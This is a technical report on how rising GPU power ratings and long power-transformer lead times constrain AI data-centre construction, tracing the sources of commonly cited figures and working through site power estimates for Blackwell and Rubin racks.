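# GPU power draw and transformer lead times as limits on the AI compute buildout

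## What the 150-watt, 1,200-watt and 210-week figures measure

Data centres that train and run AI models have become harder to power and cool because their chips draw far more power than the processors for which engineers designed older data centres. The large transformers that connect a site to the grid can also take years to arrive. To illustrate these problems, people often cite 150 watts for an older chip, 1,200 watts for a new one and 210 weeks for a transformer. All three figures have traceable sources, but the 150-watt figure began as an assumption in a cost model, the 1,200-watt figure as an expectation about a chip not yet on sale, and the 210-week figure as the upper end of a range.

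### The equipment and its units

An accelerator is a chip designed for the arithmetic of AI, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed to draw images; Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are another kind. Older data centres relied mainly on central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that run ordinary software. A chip's quoted wattage is normally its thermal design power (TDP), the sustained power that the manufacturer rates it to draw and that the cooling must remove. The same number describes both because a chip turns nearly all the electricity it draws into heat.

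Accelerators sit in servers, and servers sit in racks, which are cabinets about the size of a large refrigerator. Makers now sell AI hardware by the rack, and operators power and cool it by the rack too. According to TechInsights' *It's Getting Hot In Here*, many data centres supply about 15 kilowatts (kW, a thousand watts) per rack. That is enough for dozens of standard servers but only one of Nvidia's eight-GPU DGX H100 systems, which draws 10 kW. The eight GPUs, rated at 700 W each, account for 5.6 kW of this, and the equipment around them uses the rest.

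The gap between chip power and site power grows with scale. At a site with 100,000 accelerators rated at 1,200 W each, the accelerators would draw 120 megawatts (MW, a million watts). If each rack held 72 accelerators and drew 120 kW, the racks would draw about 167 MW, because they also hold CPUs, memory and network switches. This is the site's IT power, the power its computing equipment draws. Cooling and conversion losses would bring the total to about 200 MW. The power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is total power divided by IT power, would then be 1.2. Multiplying the chip rating by the number of chips would therefore understate the site's power by about 80 MW.

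Power, measured in watts, is the rate at which equipment uses electricity. Energy is power multiplied by time and is measured in watt-hours. The consultancy Deloitte cites an Nvidia example in which 2,000 Blackwell-generation chips train a very large model in 90 days while drawing 4 MW. The energy used is 4 MW × 24 hours × 90 days, or about 8,600 megawatt-hours. Running the same chips for 180 days would double the energy, but the transformer that feeds them could stay the same size. The electricity bill depends largely on energy, while the size of the wires, cooling plant and transformers depends on power. Deloitte predicts that data centres will use only about 2% of the world's electricity in 2025, or about 536 terawatt-hours, but it also describes grids that struggle to serve them, because a great many megawatts must be delivered to a few places.

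A transformer changes the voltage of alternating current. It has two coils of wire around a steel core. Current in the first coil magnetises the core, and the changing magnetism induces a voltage in the second. The ratio of turns between the coils sets the ratio of voltages. Power equals voltage times current, while the loss in a line grows with the square of the current, so at ten times the voltage a line carries the same power with a tenth of the current and a hundredth of the loss. Grids therefore transmit electricity at high voltage and use transformers to lower the voltage in steps near the user. Many of those steps happen in substations, fenced yards that hold transformers and switchgear, the breakers and switches that route power and isolate faults.

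Three kinds of transformer matter here:

- A power transformer is a large unit in a substation that changes voltage between the transmission grid and a site or local network.
- A generator step-up transformer raises a power plant's output to transmission voltage.
- A distribution transformer is a smaller unit that lowers the voltage near the point of use.

*Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a report to the President by the US National Infrastructure Advisory Council, a group of senior executives and officials who run infrastructure, classes transformers that operate above 34.5 kilovolts as large power transformers and the rest as distribution transformers. Manufacturers rate capacity in megavolt-amperes (MVA), which are slightly higher than the megawatts delivered, so a 200 MW site needs a little more than 200 MVA, excluding spares.

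Electricity leaves a power plant through a step-up transformer and crosses the transmission grid to a substation at or near the data centre. Power transformers there lower it to medium voltage, usually tens of thousands of volts, and distribution transformers beside the building lower it again to a few hundred. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes the remaining stages. The current passes through an uninterruptible power supply, whose batteries bridge a grid failure, and reaches the rack as direct current at about 48 volts. Converters close to the chip then bring it below 1 volt. For a given power, current rises as voltage falls, so a chip that draws 1,200 W at less than 1 volt takes more than 1,200 amperes. Every stage has to be in place before the chips can run. *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell, 2026) quotes Yury Dvorkin, lead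 author of a Johns Hopkins University study of grid equipment, as saying that without transformers, a developer can finish a data centre and still have no way to connect it.

### Where the two wattages come from

Both wattages come from a single passage in Deloitte's forecast for 2025. Deloitte reports that CPUs in older data centres ran at roughly 150 to 200 W per chip. GPUs for AI ran at 400 W until 2022, and the best 2023 models ran at 700 W. Deloitte expected the next generation, due in 2024, to run at 1,200 W.

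The CPU figure is the least well supported. Deloitte's endnote cites Semiconductor Engineering's *Examining The Impact Of Chip Power Reduction On Data Center Economics*, which promotes a power-saving product from proteanTecs. The article's cost model of a data centre with 500,000 chips of each type assumes 0.15 kW per CPU, 0.2 kW per AI accelerator and 0.35 kW per GPU, and a note warns that the results rest on assumptions. The 150 W is therefore a round input to a sales calculation, and the model's only 200 W figure is for the accelerator. The article also labels these inputs in kilowatt-hours, a unit of energy, although its arithmetic works only if they are kilowatts. The range is still usable for a rough comparison, because Liebreich's *Generative AI the power and the glory* gives a similar 100 to 200 W for the CPUs that GPUs began to displace.

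The GPU figures refer to particular products. Robeco's *The energy challenge of powering AI chips* (2023), a note from an asset manager with a fund in energy equipment, puts Nvidia's A100 at roughly 400 W and its successor, the H100, at 700 W. AIwire's *Generative AI to Account for 1.5% of World's Power Consumption by 2029* (2024) gave the 1,200 W figure for Nvidia's Blackwell before the chip reached the market. A comparison table on Sun's personal website, which is thin evidence, lists the Blackwell GPU at 1,000 W in Nvidia's ordinary eight-GPU servers and at up to 1,200 W in the denser module that pairs two GPUs with a CPU. That module as a whole draws up to 2,700 W. Across 100,000 GPUs, the difference between 1,000 W and 1,200 W adds up to 20 MW.

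The eightfold rise from 150 W to 1,200 W compares a CPU with a GPU. The rise is sixfold if the starting point is 200 W, threefold from the 400 W GPU, and about 1.7-fold from the 700 W chip of 2023.

The eightfold figure has some relevance to older buildings, since an operator who puts AI hardware into a hall from the CPU era does face a jump of that kind. In Robeco's example, replacing the servers in a data centre with a million CPU servers with GPU servers would require four to five times as much power, about 1,500 MW. The same jump is why the 15 kW rack has room for only one H100 system. But most of the jump happened once, when operators changed the type of chip. A forecaster who reads "eightfold" as the growth in accelerators' power draw will overstate the trend by a factor of nearly three.

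A chip's rating is also an imperfect measure of the burden on the grid, because a chip that draws more power may do much more work. In an Nvidia example cited by Deloitte, a training run that takes 2,000 Blackwell chips and 4 MW would have taken 8,000 chips of the previous generation and 15 MW. The power needed for the job fell by almost three quarters, even though the rating per chip rose. (Deloitte's main text puts the energy saving at more than 90%, which its endnote does not support.) Nvidia's comparison probably favours its new chips. Even so, the saving per job has not reduced total power demand, because developers keep adding computing capacity. According to Deloitte, AI data centres added about 2 gigawatts of demand worldwide in the first quarter of 2024, more than three times the addition of a year earlier. A site's power needs therefore depend at least as much on how many chips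 its owner installs as on the rating of each.

### Where the 210 weeks come from

Lead time is the time from placing an order to delivery. In *Making the connection* (2025), Wood Mackenzie, the energy consultancy that publishes the most widely cited surveys, counts it in weeks after receipt of the order. The 210-week figure, just over four years, comes from *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*, by Wood Mackenzie analysts Chopra and Boucher. They report that transformer lead times rose from around 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 weeks on average in 2024, and that large transformers, both substation units and generator step-up units, had lead times of 80 to 210 weeks.

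The National Infrastructure Advisory Council quoted these two adjoining sentences in June 2024 beside a chart that showed 120 weeks, and added a footnote on the discrepancy, saying that the 210 weeks "is presumed to be the outside extreme of the range". That is surely the right reading, though the council was inferring it from the text. Chopra and Boucher do not say what share of orders waited that long, or which kind of transformer those orders were for. The kind matters for data centres because a site that takes its power from the grid needs substation transformers, and needs a step-up transformer only if it builds its own power plant.

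A buyer with an unlucky combination of specification and supplier could still wait 210 weeks or more. Representatives of two manufacturers, Hitachi Energy and Xignux, told the council in April 2024 that buyers might wait two to four years, up from months a few years earlier. One American factory disclosed a wait of five years, or about 260 weeks. As a planning figure for a typical site, however, 210 weeks exceeded the average for its own year by 90 weeks, or nearly 21 months.

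By late 2026, the newest chips draw well over 1,200 W. *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance*, from Tom's Hardware, puts Nvidia's Rubin GPU at 2,300 W. The average lead time most often quoted for power transformers is 128 weeks. *Mind the gap*, by Boucher, Thomas and Mendrek-Laske, reported that figure for the second quarter of 2025, and the law firm Foley & Lardner was still repeating it in 2026.

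### From the numbers to a forecast

A forecast requires more than updated numbers. For the site of 100,000 accelerators, it depends on how much power each accelerator accounts for, including its share of the rest of the rack and the cooling, and on whether it draws its full rating all the time. It also depends on whether the building's wiring can deliver 120 kW to a single cabinet and whether its cooling can remove that much heat, which will differ between a new hall and a converted one.

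An average lead time can't show how long a particular site will wait for its transformer. That depends on the type and voltage the site needs, the queue at the factories that make it, and when the buyer joined that queue. A developer who ordered two years ago may be only months from delivery, whatever lead time the latest survey gives for new orders. For sites that nobody has planned yet, the wait will depend on whether factories have caught up with demand by the time the orders go in.

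A long wait for a transformer delays a project only if everything else is ready first. Song and colleagues put the construction of a data centre at 18 to 36 months and the work on the power grid at 5 to 10 years. A transformer that takes 128 weeks, about 30 months, could arrive before the building is ready if the developer orders it at the start. If the utility must first reinforce its lines, the transformer could sit in storage for years. The delay to a project therefore depends on which item arrives last and whether the developer can work around it, for instance with generators on the site. If some sites do open late, the effect on AI depends on how much computing capacity the world loses in the meantime and whether any of that loss falls on the largest training runs, whose owners can outbid almost everyone else for equipment and choose among many sites.

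## Why each accelerator draws more power

An accelerator's power rating depends on how many transistors it contains and on the voltage and speed at which they switch. Until the mid-2000s, engineers could double the transistors on a chip of a given size without raising its power, because smaller transistors ran at a lower voltage. Since then, voltage has almost stopped falling, so a much faster chip has usually needed more power, although performance has grown far faster than power use.

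### What it costs to switch a transistor

Inside a chip, a wire at the supply voltage represents a 1 and a wire at zero volts represents a 0. The wire and the transistors connected to it can hold electric charge, so they act as a capacitor. To change a 0 to a 1, the supply has to charge that capacitor. If the capacitance is C and the voltage is V, the charge is C × V, and delivering it takes C × V² of energy. Half of that energy becomes heat while the capacitor charges. The other half is stored until the wire returns to 0, when it also becomes heat.

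Multiplying this energy by the number of cycles per second gives the switching power, to which leakage adds a second term:

P ≈ α × C × V² × f + V × I

Here C is the chip's total capacitance, and f is the clock frequency in ticks per second. The activity, α, is the average share of that capacitance that charges and discharges in each tick. I is the leakage current, which flows through transistors even when they are off.

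Raising a chip's clock speed usually requires raising its voltage too, because transistors switch faster at a higher voltage. Switching power is proportional to the clock speed times the square of the voltage, so raising both by 10% multiplies it by 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1, or about 1.33. If leakage is negligible, a 1,200 W chip would then draw about 1,600 W and do at most 10% more work. The 100,000 accelerators at the example site would draw 160 MW instead of 120 MW. Conversely, lowering voltage and clock speed by 10% cuts switching power by 27% and speed by only 10%.

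### Why smaller transistors no longer hold power down

Engineers call the old pattern Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard, who described it with colleagues at IBM in 1974. If a new manufacturing process shrinks every dimension of a transistor to 0.7 of its former size, each transistor takes up half the area and its capacitance falls to 0.7 of its former value. If the voltage falls by the same factor, the electric field inside the transistor stays the same, and the clock can run about 1.4 times as fast. The power per transistor then falls to 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half, of its former value. With twice as many transistors each using half the power, the chip runs faster at the same power per square millimetre.

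All this required the voltage to keep falling, which leakage eventually prevented. A transistor turns on when its input voltage passes a threshold. To run at a lower supply voltage without losing speed, it needs a lower threshold, but leakage grows roughly tenfold for every 0.1 volts that the threshold drops. By the mid-2000s, further voltage cuts would have wasted more power through leakage than they saved in switching.

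With the voltage fixed, the same shrink raises the power per square millimetre. If the clock still runs 1.4 times as fast, each transistor draws as much power as before, and the power per square millimetre doubles. If the clock speed stays the same, each transistor draws 70% as much power as before, but the power per square millimetre still rises by 40%.

Even that saving of 30% per transistor is optimistic. As TechInsights pointed out when the H100 was new, chip manufacturers advertise power savings of 20% to 30% with each new process, but those figures leave out the wires. Narrower wires have more resistance, which cancels most or all of the gain in a typical processor. Designers who want more performance therefore have little choice but to use the additional transistors, which leaves customers with more heat to remove.

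The power ratings of ordinary server processors have also risen. ServeTheHome's *Why Servers Are Using So Much Power TDP Growth Over Time* shows that ratings for Intel's CPUs for two-processor servers were fairly stable from 2008 to 2016 and have climbed quickly since 2019. By 2024, both Intel and AMD were discussing 500 W for their top models.

### Where the extra power goes

The simplest way to build a more powerful accelerator is to make its chip bigger. Chipmakers print circuits by projecting a pattern onto a silicon wafer, and the printing equipment can expose an area of only about 26 by 33 millimetres at a time. Nvidia's chips have often come close to this limit, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study by Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026). A larger chip has more capacitance to charge, so at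 the same voltage, clock speed and activity, its power draw grows roughly in proportion to its area.

Nvidia went past the limit with its 2024 Blackwell generation by joining two dies, or separate pieces of silicon, in one package. A fast connection lets software use the pair as a single GPU. Nvidia had put two dies on one board as early as 2012, but the connection between them was slow. Smaller dies also cost less to make, because each defect spoils less silicon.

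Since the P100 of 2016, the package of Nvidia's main data-centre GPUs has also contained high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips next to the processor. Every bit that crosses between memory and processor charges a wire, so the power for memory traffic grows with the number of bits per second. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the P100 generation moved up to 732 gigabytes per second and the B300 moves 7,700. Nvidia now lists 19,200 for Rubin. At an illustrative 4 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit, memory traffic at full speed would take about 250 W on the B300 and 610 W on Rubin. The links between GPUs add to the power in the same way, and each Rubin GPU can exchange 3,000 gigabytes per second with its neighbours.

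The last choice is to run the same silicon harder. According to Tom's Hardware, another 500 W could let Rubin hold a higher clock through long training runs, slow down less often to avoid overheating, and keep more of its arithmetic units busy at once, which raises α in the formula. The memory and links could also run faster. A higher power limit would also let Nvidia sell more of the chips it makes, because chips vary and the weaker ones need a higher voltage to reach the intended clock.

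### Ratings from the P100 to Rubin

The table gives power ratings for Nvidia's GPUs and two recent AMD chips. The Nvidia ratings are for the versions that go into multi-GPU servers, where they can draw more power than plug-in cards. The table leaves out Google's TPUs, which Google builds mainly for its own data centres and for rental.

| Year | Chip | Rating (W) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Nvidia P100 | 300 | Nvidia rating |
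| 2017 | Nvidia V100 | 300 | Nvidia rating |
| 2020 | Nvidia A100 | 400 | Nvidia rating; some versions up to 500 |
| 2022 | Nvidia H100 | 700 | Nvidia rating |
| 2024 | Nvidia B200 | 1,000 | Estimate from Nvidia's eight-GPU system; up to 1,200 in the GB200 module |
| 2025 | Nvidia B300 | 1,100 | Estimate by Del Sozzo and colleagues from Nvidia's eight-GPU system |
| 2025 | AMD MI355X | about 1,400 | AMD rating, calculated from Del Sozzo and colleagues' comparison with the B300 |
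| 2026 | Nvidia Rubin | 1,800 or 2,300 | Press reports |
| 2026 | AMD MI455X | about 1,700 | Press projection |

The early Nvidia figures are reliable. ServeTheHome sent its chart of them to Nvidia before publishing it, and Nvidia approved it. The B300 probably runs above 1,100 W in Nvidia's denser racks, as the B200 does.

The evidence for Rubin's power figures is much weaker. Nvidia's specification page lists the chip's speed, memory and links but not its wattage. Tom's Hardware attributes the 2,300 W figure to the investment bank KeyBanc, via a social media post, and says Nvidia originally announced 1,800 W. But HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* reports that Nvidia does not disclose the chip's power. The Tom's Hardware article also put Rubin's memory bandwidth at 22,200 gigabytes per second, 16% above the figure Nvidia now publishes, so Nvidia may have changed other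 specifications since then.

The two reported ratings, 1,800 W and 2,300 W, may both be right if they describe the same chip at two power settings that the buyer can choose between. Hashrate Index's *nvidia vera rubin nvl72 specs breakdown*, a thin source, lists the 72-GPU Rubin rack at about 190 kW at one setting and about 230 kW at a higher one. The 40 kW difference is roughly 550 W per GPU, close to the 500 W difference between the ratings.

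The B200 has a higher power rating than the H100 because it has two dies instead of one. Power per die, including memory, fell from 700 W to 500 W. Rubin also has two dies, but its rating works out to 900 W to 1,150 W per die, so most of the latest increase must come from busier circuits, faster memory and links, and higher clocks.

### Why buyers accept hotter chips

Buyers get much more computing for the extra power. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that among the fastest Nvidia GPUs of each year, peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic grew by 68.7% a year from 2007 to 2025, while power draw grew by 8.6% a year. Speed per watt therefore grew by about 55% a year, doubling every 1.57 years.

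New manufacturing processes save little power, and much of the gain came instead from changes in what the transistors do. In 2017 Nvidia introduced Tensor Cores, blocks of circuitry that multiply small tables of numbers. An ordinary GPU core does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, while an early Tensor Core did 64 of each, so the energy used to fetch and interpret each instruction was spread over many more calculations. Using shorter numbers also helped, because a 16-bit number has half as many digits to store and move as a 32-bit one. Halving the length usually doubles the speed.

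Electricity is also cheap compared with the chip. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, running another 500 W all year costs about $350, before cooling. The most expensive GPU in the MIT dataset launched at $55,000. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. The owner of such an expensive chip loses more by running it slowly than by paying for the extra power.

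Using faster chips also means there are fewer to connect. When thousands of GPUs train one model, they constantly exchange results, and each one adds to the cabling, switches and waiting time. Writing about Rubin, Tom's Hardware says that large cloud companies care more about the performance of the whole system than of one GPU, and that a job that needs fewer GPUs puts less load on the network. Packing chips tightly together makes sense for the same reason. Nvidia's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* reports that the company's fastest links connected groups of eight GPUs in the H100's generation and groups of 72 with Blackwell.

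These arguments are strongest when chips are scarce and power is plentiful. If the site's power is the limit, higher clocks are a poor choice. For example, 100 MW can run 100,000 chips that draw 1,000 W each. Raising voltage and clock by 10% cuts that number to about 75,000 and lowers the site's total output by 17%. Lowering both by 10% lets the site run about 137,000 chips and raises output by 23%, but the owner has to buy 37,000 more chips. A developer with a small grid connection and a large budget should therefore prefer the lower setting.

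Nvidia has adapted its sales pitch to these customers. In *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72*, Hsiao (2026) writes that the company now presents electricity as a bigger constraint than silicon. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia touts benefits of its DSX MaxLPS site power management approach* describes an Nvidia presentation that fits 40,000 Rubin GPUs into a 100 MW site. That leaves 2,500 W per GPU for the chip, the rest of the rack and the cooling, which would be very tight if every chip drew 2,300 W at once. Nvidia's scheme depends on software that moves power between racks as their needs change.

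### How much more work a Rubin watt does

The table compares the peak speeds that Nvidia publishes for Rubin, the newest chip, with the B300 speeds in the MIT study, in petaflops (a thousand trillion operations per second). It leaves out the higher speeds that Nvidia quotes for data in which many of the numbers are zero. The last two columns show how much the work per watt improves, assuming the B300 draws 1,100 W.

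| Number format | B300 | Rubin | Per watt at 1,800 W | Per watt at 2,300 W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.25 | 4 | 1.1 times | 0.85 times |
| 8-bit | 4.5 | 17.5 | 2.4 times | 1.9 times |
| 4-bit | 14 | 35 | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |

At the higher power rating, Rubin does less 16-bit arithmetic per watt than its predecessor, slightly more 4-bit arithmetic, and much more 8-bit arithmetic. Nvidia claimed that Rubin was up to five times as fast as Blackwell, but HWCooling concluded that Nvidia had apparently compared both of Rubin's dies with one of Blackwell's. The like-for-like ratio was 2.5, the same as in the 4-bit row of the table.

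Nvidia's measurements of finished systems show far larger gains. In July 2026 Nvidia reported that CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, had run the language model DeepSeek-R1 on Rubin racks at ten times as many tokens per second per megawatt as on Blackwell racks. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) A month later, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) put the gain over the GB300 at up to 30 times for software agents that write code.

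The arithmetic units can't account for a tenfold gain, let alone a thirtyfold one. The speed of generating text often depends more on how fast the chip reads its memory than on how fast it does arithmetic, and Rubin's memory is about 2.5 times as fast as the B300's. The rest of the gain presumably comes from the links, the software and the choice of test. These results are for running trained models, so they are a poor guide to training.

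Nvidia projects that training a very large model in a month will take a quarter as many GPUs with Rubin as with the GB200. If the GB200's chips draw 1,200 W each and Rubin's draw 2,300 W, the chips for that job would need about half as much power. Nvidia sells the product, and the workload suits it, but a halving is plausible and is a better planning figure than a tenfold reduction.

### How fast ratings have grown

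Del Sozzo and colleagues collected the specifications of 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs, from the company's first in 2007 to the B300 in 2025. They estimated the yearly growth in power ratings by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of wattage over time. Across all 102 GPUs, the rating grew by 4.6% a year and doubled about every 15 years. For the 18 GPUs that were the fastest of their year, it grew by 8.6% a year and doubled every 8.45 years. They count a two-die package as one GPU, and on that basis the ratings of these top chips rose from 171 W to 1,100 W.

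The trend for all the GPUs fits loosely, accounting for only 16% of the variation (R² = 0.16), against 73% for the trend in the fastest chips. Calculated from the sample sizes and R² values, the 90% confidence intervals are roughly 3% to 6% a year for all the GPUs and 6% to 11% for the fastest. These intervals are approximate because, unlike those Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated, they don't allow for uneven scatter in the data.

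Epoch AI found a similar result by estimating the power used to train notable AI models. It found that power per GPU grew by only a few percent a year. Total power for the largest training runs more than doubled every year, mostly because developers used more GPUs.

If power draw grows 8.6% a year, an eightfold rise takes 25 years, and at 4.6% it takes 46. Most of the jump from 150 W to 1,200 W came from the switch from CPUs to GPUs. The gap between CPUs and GPUs from the same year is much smaller. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the B300 at 2.2 to 3.1 times the power of the leading CPUs of 2025.

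The lower of the two MIT figures also reflects Nvidia's product range. A standard plug-in card can draw at most about 300 W, and 60 of the 102 GPUs have ratings between 200 W and 300 W. Many of these are modest products for small servers, but each counts as much in the trend as an H100. The 8.6% figure is more relevant to a large AI site.

Even 8.6% is probably too low for forecasting, because growth has sped up. The top rating rose from 171 W in 2007 to 300 W in 2017, or about 6% a year, and then to 1,100 W in 2025, or nearly 18% a year. A single curve fitted to both periods understates the recent rate. Epoch AI's estimate also misses the newest chips, because its data on the largest models end in early 2025, too early to include the B300 or Rubin.

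The acceleration therefore began before 2024, with the A100 and H100. If the top rating had grown by 8.6% a year from the H100's 700 W, it would have reached about 900 W in 2025 and 970 W in 2026. The B300 is moderately above that path. Rubin's 1,800 W rating is nearly twice the 2026 projection, and its 2,300 W rating is more than twice. One chip is weak evidence of a new trend, particularly when its maker hasn't published the number. But AMD's ratings are also rising, and Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia raised Rubin's power specifically to stay ahead of AMD's MI455X. This competition could push ratings up for several more years.

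Manufacturing problems may slow the rise in power per accelerator. Nvidia had planned to put four dies in one package for Rubin Ultra, the successor to Rubin. According to *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* (Shilov, 2026), the company dropped that plan because of concerns about whether it could build the part reliably. A simpler package would probably have a lower power rating than the four-die design. Customers would then need more packages for the same amount of computing, so their sites might need just as much power.

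## How to estimate the power a site needs

A site's estimated power is the number of accelerators times the rating of each, plus the power drawn by the other equipment in and around the racks, all multiplied by the PUE. The figures must all be for peak power or all for average power. A developer should use peak figures, because transformers, cables and cooling plant have to handle the peak load.

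Epoch AI has worked out typical ratios of site power to GPU power for Nvidia's GB200 rack, which holds 72 Blackwell GPUs. At peak, the servers draw 1.53 times as much as their GPUs alone. Network switches and management machines multiply that by 1.14, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply it by another 1.4. The site therefore needs 2.44 W for every watt of GPU rating. If the manufacturer publishes a rating for the whole rack, the developer can start from that figure and leave out the 1.53 factor.

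### The example site

The example site's 100,000 accelerators fill 1,389 racks, each drawing 120 kW. In each rack, the GPUs account for 86 kW, and the CPUs, memory, switches and power supplies use the other 34 kW. The racks draw 167 MW in total, and cooling and losses outside them add about 33 MW, bringing the site to 200 MW. The chip ratings leave out 80 MW of this, made up of that 33 MW and about 47 MW for the other equipment in the racks.

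These assumptions give a low estimate. The 120 kW is a round figure for Blackwell racks, used for example in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure* (2025). Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst who follows Nvidia's suppliers, put the GB200 rack at 132 kW, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GB200 NVL72 AI server*. Epoch AI's factor of 1.53 also gives 132 kW. The example also leaves out switches and storage outside the GPU racks. Using Epoch AI's factors for both the racks and this other equipment raises the IT power to 209 MW and the site's total to about 250 MW at the same PUE. The 200 MW figure is good enough for comparing sites, but a developer ordering equipment for these chips should plan for about 250 MW.

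The PUE matters almost as much. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, and 1.4 for other owners. Published PUEs are usually annual averages, so they understate the PUE on hot afternoons, when cooling uses the most power. Google averaged 1.09 in 2025, while the Uptime Institute, which surveys the industry, reports an average of 1.44 for data centres of 30 MW or more. For the example's 167 MW of IT power, a PUE of 1.1 gives a 183 MW site and a PUE of 1.4 gives a 233 MW site, so the choice of cooling can change the size of the grid connection by 50 MW.

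### The same site with Rubin racks

The usual estimate for Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack, 190 to 230 kW, comes from a post Kuo wrote after the CES trade show in January 2026, which the Chinese engineering site 热设计网 reproduces in *郭明祺关于英伟达VR200的一些最新更新整理*. Kuo's checks with suppliers indicated that the two wattages reported for the Rubin GPU are settings of the same design, Max-Q at about 1,800 W (190 kW for the rack) and Max-P at about 2,300 W (230 kW for the rack). SemiAnalysis' *VR NVL72 BoM + Power* gives the same two wattages.

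Nvidia has since confirmed the upper figure almost exactly. Its documentation uses 227 kW as the rack's thermal design power at Max-P. *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, from the server maker Supermicro, sizes cooling for the same figure. The research firm TrendForce (2026) puts the rack at about 225 kW, and Gigabyte, another server maker, lists its version at up to 240 kW. The 190 kW figure for the lower setting still comes only from Kuo.

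The table applies these ratings to the example, without adding anything for equipment outside the GPU racks.

| Rack of 72 GPUs | Rack power (kW) | IT power for 100,000 GPUs (MW) | GPUs that fit in 167 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200, as in the example | 120 | 167 | 100,000 |
| GB200, Kuo | 132 | 183 | 91,000 |
| GB300, Kuo | 140 | 194 | 86,000 |
| GB300, TrendForce | 150 | 208 | 80,000 |
| Vera Rubin at Max-Q, Kuo | 190 | 264 | 63,000 |
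| Vera Rubin at Max-P, Nvidia | 227 | 315 | 53,000 |
| Vera Rubin at Max-P, Kuo | 230 | 319 | 52,000 |

At a PUE of 1.2, which accounts for cooling and power losses, 100,000 Rubin GPUs would need a site of 317 to 383 MW. Supermicro's blueprint allows more power per GPU, with 5 MW for 1,152 GPUs, or about 4,300 W each. The GPU racks account for only 3.6 MW of that. Multiplying Nvidia's 227 kW per rack by Epoch AI's factor of 1.14 for other IT equipment and by a PUE of 1.2 gives nearly the same power per GPU. At that rate, a 200 MW site could power about 46,000 Rubin GPUs.

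Rack power alone can be a misleading guide to a site's power needs, because future racks will also hold more dies. In 2025 Nvidia showed a Rubin Ultra rack that would draw up to 600 kW but hold 576 dies, compared with 144 in a Vera Rubin rack. Power per die would fall by about a third. Such a rack is harder to cool and wire, but it doesn't by itself raise the site's power needs. The 600 kW figure may change, because Nvidia has reportedly dropped the four-die package since showing the design.

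### Computing per megawatt

A site with a fixed grid connection will hold fewer chips of each new generation, so its chip count will fall even if its computing capacity grows. In Epoch AI's data, a GB200 GPU has a peak speed of 5 petaflops in 8-bit arithmetic, so 100,000 of them provide 500 exaflops (an exaflop is a thousand petaflops). The 167 MW they need can run 53,000 Rubin GPUs at full power. At Nvidia's published 17.5 petaflops each, those provide about 925 exaflops, or 1.85 times as much computing from about half as many chips.

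The comparison depends on the number format. In 16-bit arithmetic, the GB200 GPUs provide 250 exaflops and the Rubin GPUs about 210, so the upgrade would make the site slower. Epoch AI believes most of the largest training runs now use 8-bit numbers, so the 8-bit comparison is the better guide. All of these figures are peak speeds, and real training reaches only part of them.

A forecast therefore needs both the number of megawatts and the generation of hardware that will use them. An owner who replaces the GB200 racks gets 85% more 8-bit computing without a new transformer, provided the building can power and cool racks that each draw almost twice as much.

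### What the equipment draws in use

A rating is a planning figure and, according to Nvidia's glossary, doesn't predict the power a real workload will use. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compared peak and average power for machines with both figures available, and found that the peak was about 1.5 times the average during a standard benchmark. Boyle of Nvidia told SiliconANGLE (2026) that a data centre with a gigawatt of provisioned power probably uses only 600 MW. Nvidia has an interest in this claim because it sells a remedy for the unused power, but the figure is close to the 670 MW that the 1.5 ratio implies.

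Some of the gap comes from interruptions, when chips wait for data or training jobs stop to save their progress or restart after a fault. The gap also depends on the type of work. Xie, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems*, analysed measured power traces and found that training power rises and falls over seconds, in time with the steps of the training run. Power for online inference (running finished models for users) varies mostly over tens of seconds or longer. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute and then exchange results together, so their peaks coincide. Racks that serve different users are less likely to peak at the same moment, so a site full of them has more power to spare.

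An operator can use the spare power by installing more hardware than the site could run at full rating. This is called oversubscription, and it is only safe with power caps, which limit what a chip or rack may draw. A chip stays under its cap by lowering its clock speed and voltage. Max-Q is a fixed cap. Software can also adjust the caps so that busy racks can use power that idle ones don't need, and every rack slows down if the total gets too close to the site's limit. Operators have a large incentive to oversubscribe. Epoch AI estimates that land, buildings and utility works cost about $12 million per megawatt of IT power, before any computing hardware.

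### Nvidia's claim of 40% more GPUs

Nvidia's plan for 40,000 Rubin GPUs in a 100 MW site relies on its version of this scheme, DSX MaxLPS, which it presented at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026. Nvidia says DSX MaxLPS allows up to 40% more GPUs for the same site power. It says the software reads the power use of GPUs and racks every few seconds and sends each GPU a new power limit through its server's management chip. The software is too slow to respond to spikes that last milliseconds, so hardware and electrical protection have to handle them.

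Simple arithmetic reproduces the 40%. Nvidia assumes a PUE of 1.1, which leaves 91 MW for IT equipment. That is enough for 400 racks rated at 227 kW each, or 28,800 GPUs. Fitting 40,000 GPUs takes 556 racks, which can draw only 164 kW each on average, or 72% of their rating. They would have to draw even less to leave power for the switches between racks.

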